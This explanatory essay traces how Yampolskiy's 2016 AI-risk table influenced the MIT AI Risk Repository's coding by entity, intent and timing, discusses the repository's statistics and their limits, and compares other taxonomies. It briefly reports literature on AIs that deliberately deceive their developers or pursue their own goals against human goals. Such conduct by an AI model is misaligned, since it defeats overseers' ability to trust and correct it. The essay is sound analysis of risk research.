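|---|---|---|
| a and b (on purpose) | External | Intentional |
| c and d (by mistake) | External | Unintentional |
| e and f (environment) | External | Environmental |
| g and h (independently) | Internal | Unintentional |

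The last line excludes an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but such cases are common in the literature. In the finished database, 51% of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals describe an AI that causes the risk intentionally, while only 6% describe one that causes it unintentionally.

Three members of the team then tried the scheme on a set of risks and found several problems. "Cause" was too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. The coders had mostly been noting who or what was acting, so they renamed the variable "actor" and gave it the values AI, human, and "other and ambiguous". They included "other" partly because one paper mentioned aliens. That paper may well have been Yampolskiy's, which is in the database.

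They also moved "environmental" from the intent variable to the "actor" variable. Coders had always used it to record that nobody was acting, and every risk they had marked this way could also count as unintentional. The move fits Yampolskiy's "environmental" examples, most of which lack a responsible human.

In the second round, two coders reduced every variable to three values and merged "environmental" into "other". In the third, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One reviewer objected that "actor" blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone isn't an actor. The team changed the word to "entity". It also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found too vague.

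The final version has three variables with three values each, or 27 combinations:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other |

A coder can now record what is known and mark the rest "other", which Yampolskiy's table doesn't allow. If investigators know that a programmer reversed a sign before release but not why, they can enter "human", "other" and "pre-deployment". But "other" covers very different things. An entry about a cosmic ray and an entry worded too vaguely to classify could both be marked "other" for entity.

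This scheme has no separate category for competition. Slattery and colleagues list it as one of 24 subdomains in their classification of harms and code its causes as they do for any other risk. In 65% of the entries on competition, they attribute the risk to human decisions. Authors disagree about whether the harm is intended, with 40% of those entries coded as intentional and 45% as unintentional.

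### Why "AI" isn't the same as "independently"

Most of the repository's "AI" entries probably aren't successors of boxes g and h. Yampolskiy's last column requires a system to change itself, but Slattery and colleagues choose "AI" whenever an author presents the risk as the result of an AI system's decision or action.

Yampolskiy classifies a program that mishears a command as a mistake, in box d. In the repository, a risk described as "the AI misinterprets the user" would probably get the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". That is the second most common combination in the database, with 14% of entries.

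The same applies to many familiar problems. The coders attributed to AI 87% of the entries on false or misleading information, 71% of those on unfair discrimination, and 66% of those on systems that lack ability or reliability. In most such cases, people trained the system on poor data or released it too early, and the system hasn't rewritten itself. Yampolskiy would usually classify these cases as mistakes.

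The wording of a source can decide whether the entity behind a risk is coded as an AI or a human. "The hiring system discriminates against women" suggests an AI, while "the company trained its hiring system on biased records" suggests a human, though both sentences could describe the same event. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the sources presented them, to avoid adding their own interpretations. This keeps the database faithful to its sources, but someone who wants to know whom to hold responsible will often need more than the label.

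### What the database contains

The March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team found 43 through a systematic search in April 2024 and by following up references and suggestions, and added the other 31 later on the advice of experts. The team could code 1,480 of the risks by cause. Most of the rest either lacked the necessary information or didn't describe a risk.

| Variable | Shares of entries |
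|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment 13%, post-deployment 62%, other 25% |

Entries that are both human and intentional make up about 23% of the total, and this is the closest figure to Yampolskiy's "on purpose" column. Intentional entries as a whole make up 35%, but in about a third of them the entity is an AI or unspecified. The equal shares for intentional and unintentional risks don't mean that people cause half of all AI harm on purpose.

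The most common combination is a human acting intentionally after deployment (box b, at least by name), with 18% of entries. Humans acting intentionally before deployment (box a, again by name) account for only 2%. Yampolskiy thought malicious design was the most important problem in AI safety, so the 2% figure looks like evidence that later authors ignored him.

One reason to doubt this is that the database has few pre-deployment entries of any kind. If timing were unrelated to who caused a risk or why, 13% of the 23%, or about 3% of all entries, would be human, intentional and pre-deployment. The actual figure is only slightly lower, at 2%.

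The more important reason is that the coders dated each risk by when it occurs, while Yampolskiy meant to date when a system becomes dangerous. His examples for box a include robot soldiers and software that criminals build to break the law. Both are designed to be dangerous, but the harm occurs when they are used. In the repository, 89% of the entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are post-deployment, and only 3% are pre-deployment. For fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 94% are post-deployment and none are clearly pre-deployment. Much of what Yampolskiy meant by malicious design is probably in the 18%.

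Sabotage during development is more likely to be labelled pre-deployment. That label applies to 23% of the entries on security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment could lead people to overlook threats from development itself. The warning is reasonable, but the 2% is a poor measure of how much attention malicious developers get.

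### Why the shares aren't probabilities

Each entry is a risk category or subcategory from a framework. Every entry counts once, regardless of how likely the harm is or how many people it would hurt, so a warning about human extinction counts the same as a warning about plagiarism.

The shares also depend on how finely authors divide their subjects. Suppose ten frameworks each mention sabotage once, and an eleventh lists 30 kinds of online scam. The database would contain three times as many entries on scams, even though ten times as many documents mention sabotage. Something like this may have happened with timing. Only 13% of entries are pre-deployment, but 46 of the 74 documents contain at least one, compared with 69 that contain at least one post-deployment entry.

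The database can count one idea three times. It includes three frameworks with the same lead author, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Slattery and colleagues note that some risks in these frameworks are nearly identical. The 74 documents also include Yampolskiy's paper and the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the database counts some risks that the 2016 table helped to define.

A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that two independent reviewers would have reduced the chance of error or bias, and they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. A second reviewer's coding would probably still show large differences, such as 62% against 13% for timing, but it might break the tie between intentional and unintentional risks, because 1% of the coded entries is only about 15 risks.

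An expert who reviewed the scheme suggested also recording severity and probability, since policymakers would want both. The team left that for later. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues has since provided probability estimates, which are a much better guide to what people in the field expect than how often a risk appears in the database.

### Influence and resemblance

The repository shows the table's influence most clearly, because its makers named their starting point and documented each change. It has also spread parts of the table to people who may never have read Yampolskiy's paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker uses the repository's definition of intent. Grey and Segerie mention, as a useful complement to their own categories, the repository's questions about who causes a risk, when it emerges and whether anyone intends it.

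Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme may not be independent of Yampolskiy's, though it seems quite different. It classifies AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is involved. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Yampolskiy's table as a similar matrix "with lower resolution" and thank him for his ideas. Yampolskiy, in turn, cited Turchin's 2015 maps and thanked him for comments on a draft. Agreement between the two schemes is therefore weak evidence that either has found the natural way to divide the subject.

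Turchin and Denkenberger are right that their table is more detailed than the 2016 one. It has eight levels of AI power and ten kinds of agency, which makes 80 boxes, though many are empty. One column is for people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as company owners who put profit before safety. The 2016 table has no place for these reckless developers. Another column covers arms races and similar interactions, in which nobody needs to want the outcome. They also include disasters that happen because an AI that could have prevented them doesn't exist, though these are hard to describe as dangers from AI.

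The extra categories help describe what contributed to an accident, but deciding which contributor mattered most still takes judgment. Turchin and Denkenberger believe that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it. They use the fatal Uber crash as an example of human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but they also say that the car's ability to recognize pedestrians clearly should be improved. Others have blamed the disabled emergency brake and the pressure on the engineers who disabled it.

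Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme resembles the 2016 table more closely than theirs does. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which roughly match "on purpose", "independently", "by mistake" and Hendrycks and colleagues' version of "environment". The similarity alone is poor evidence of borrowing, because anyone who asks whether people meant to do harm is likely to arrive at some of the same categories. Landwehr and colleagues had separated deliberate software flaws from inadvertent ones in 1994, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written about misuse, accidents and structure in 2019, and misalignment was already a standard worry.
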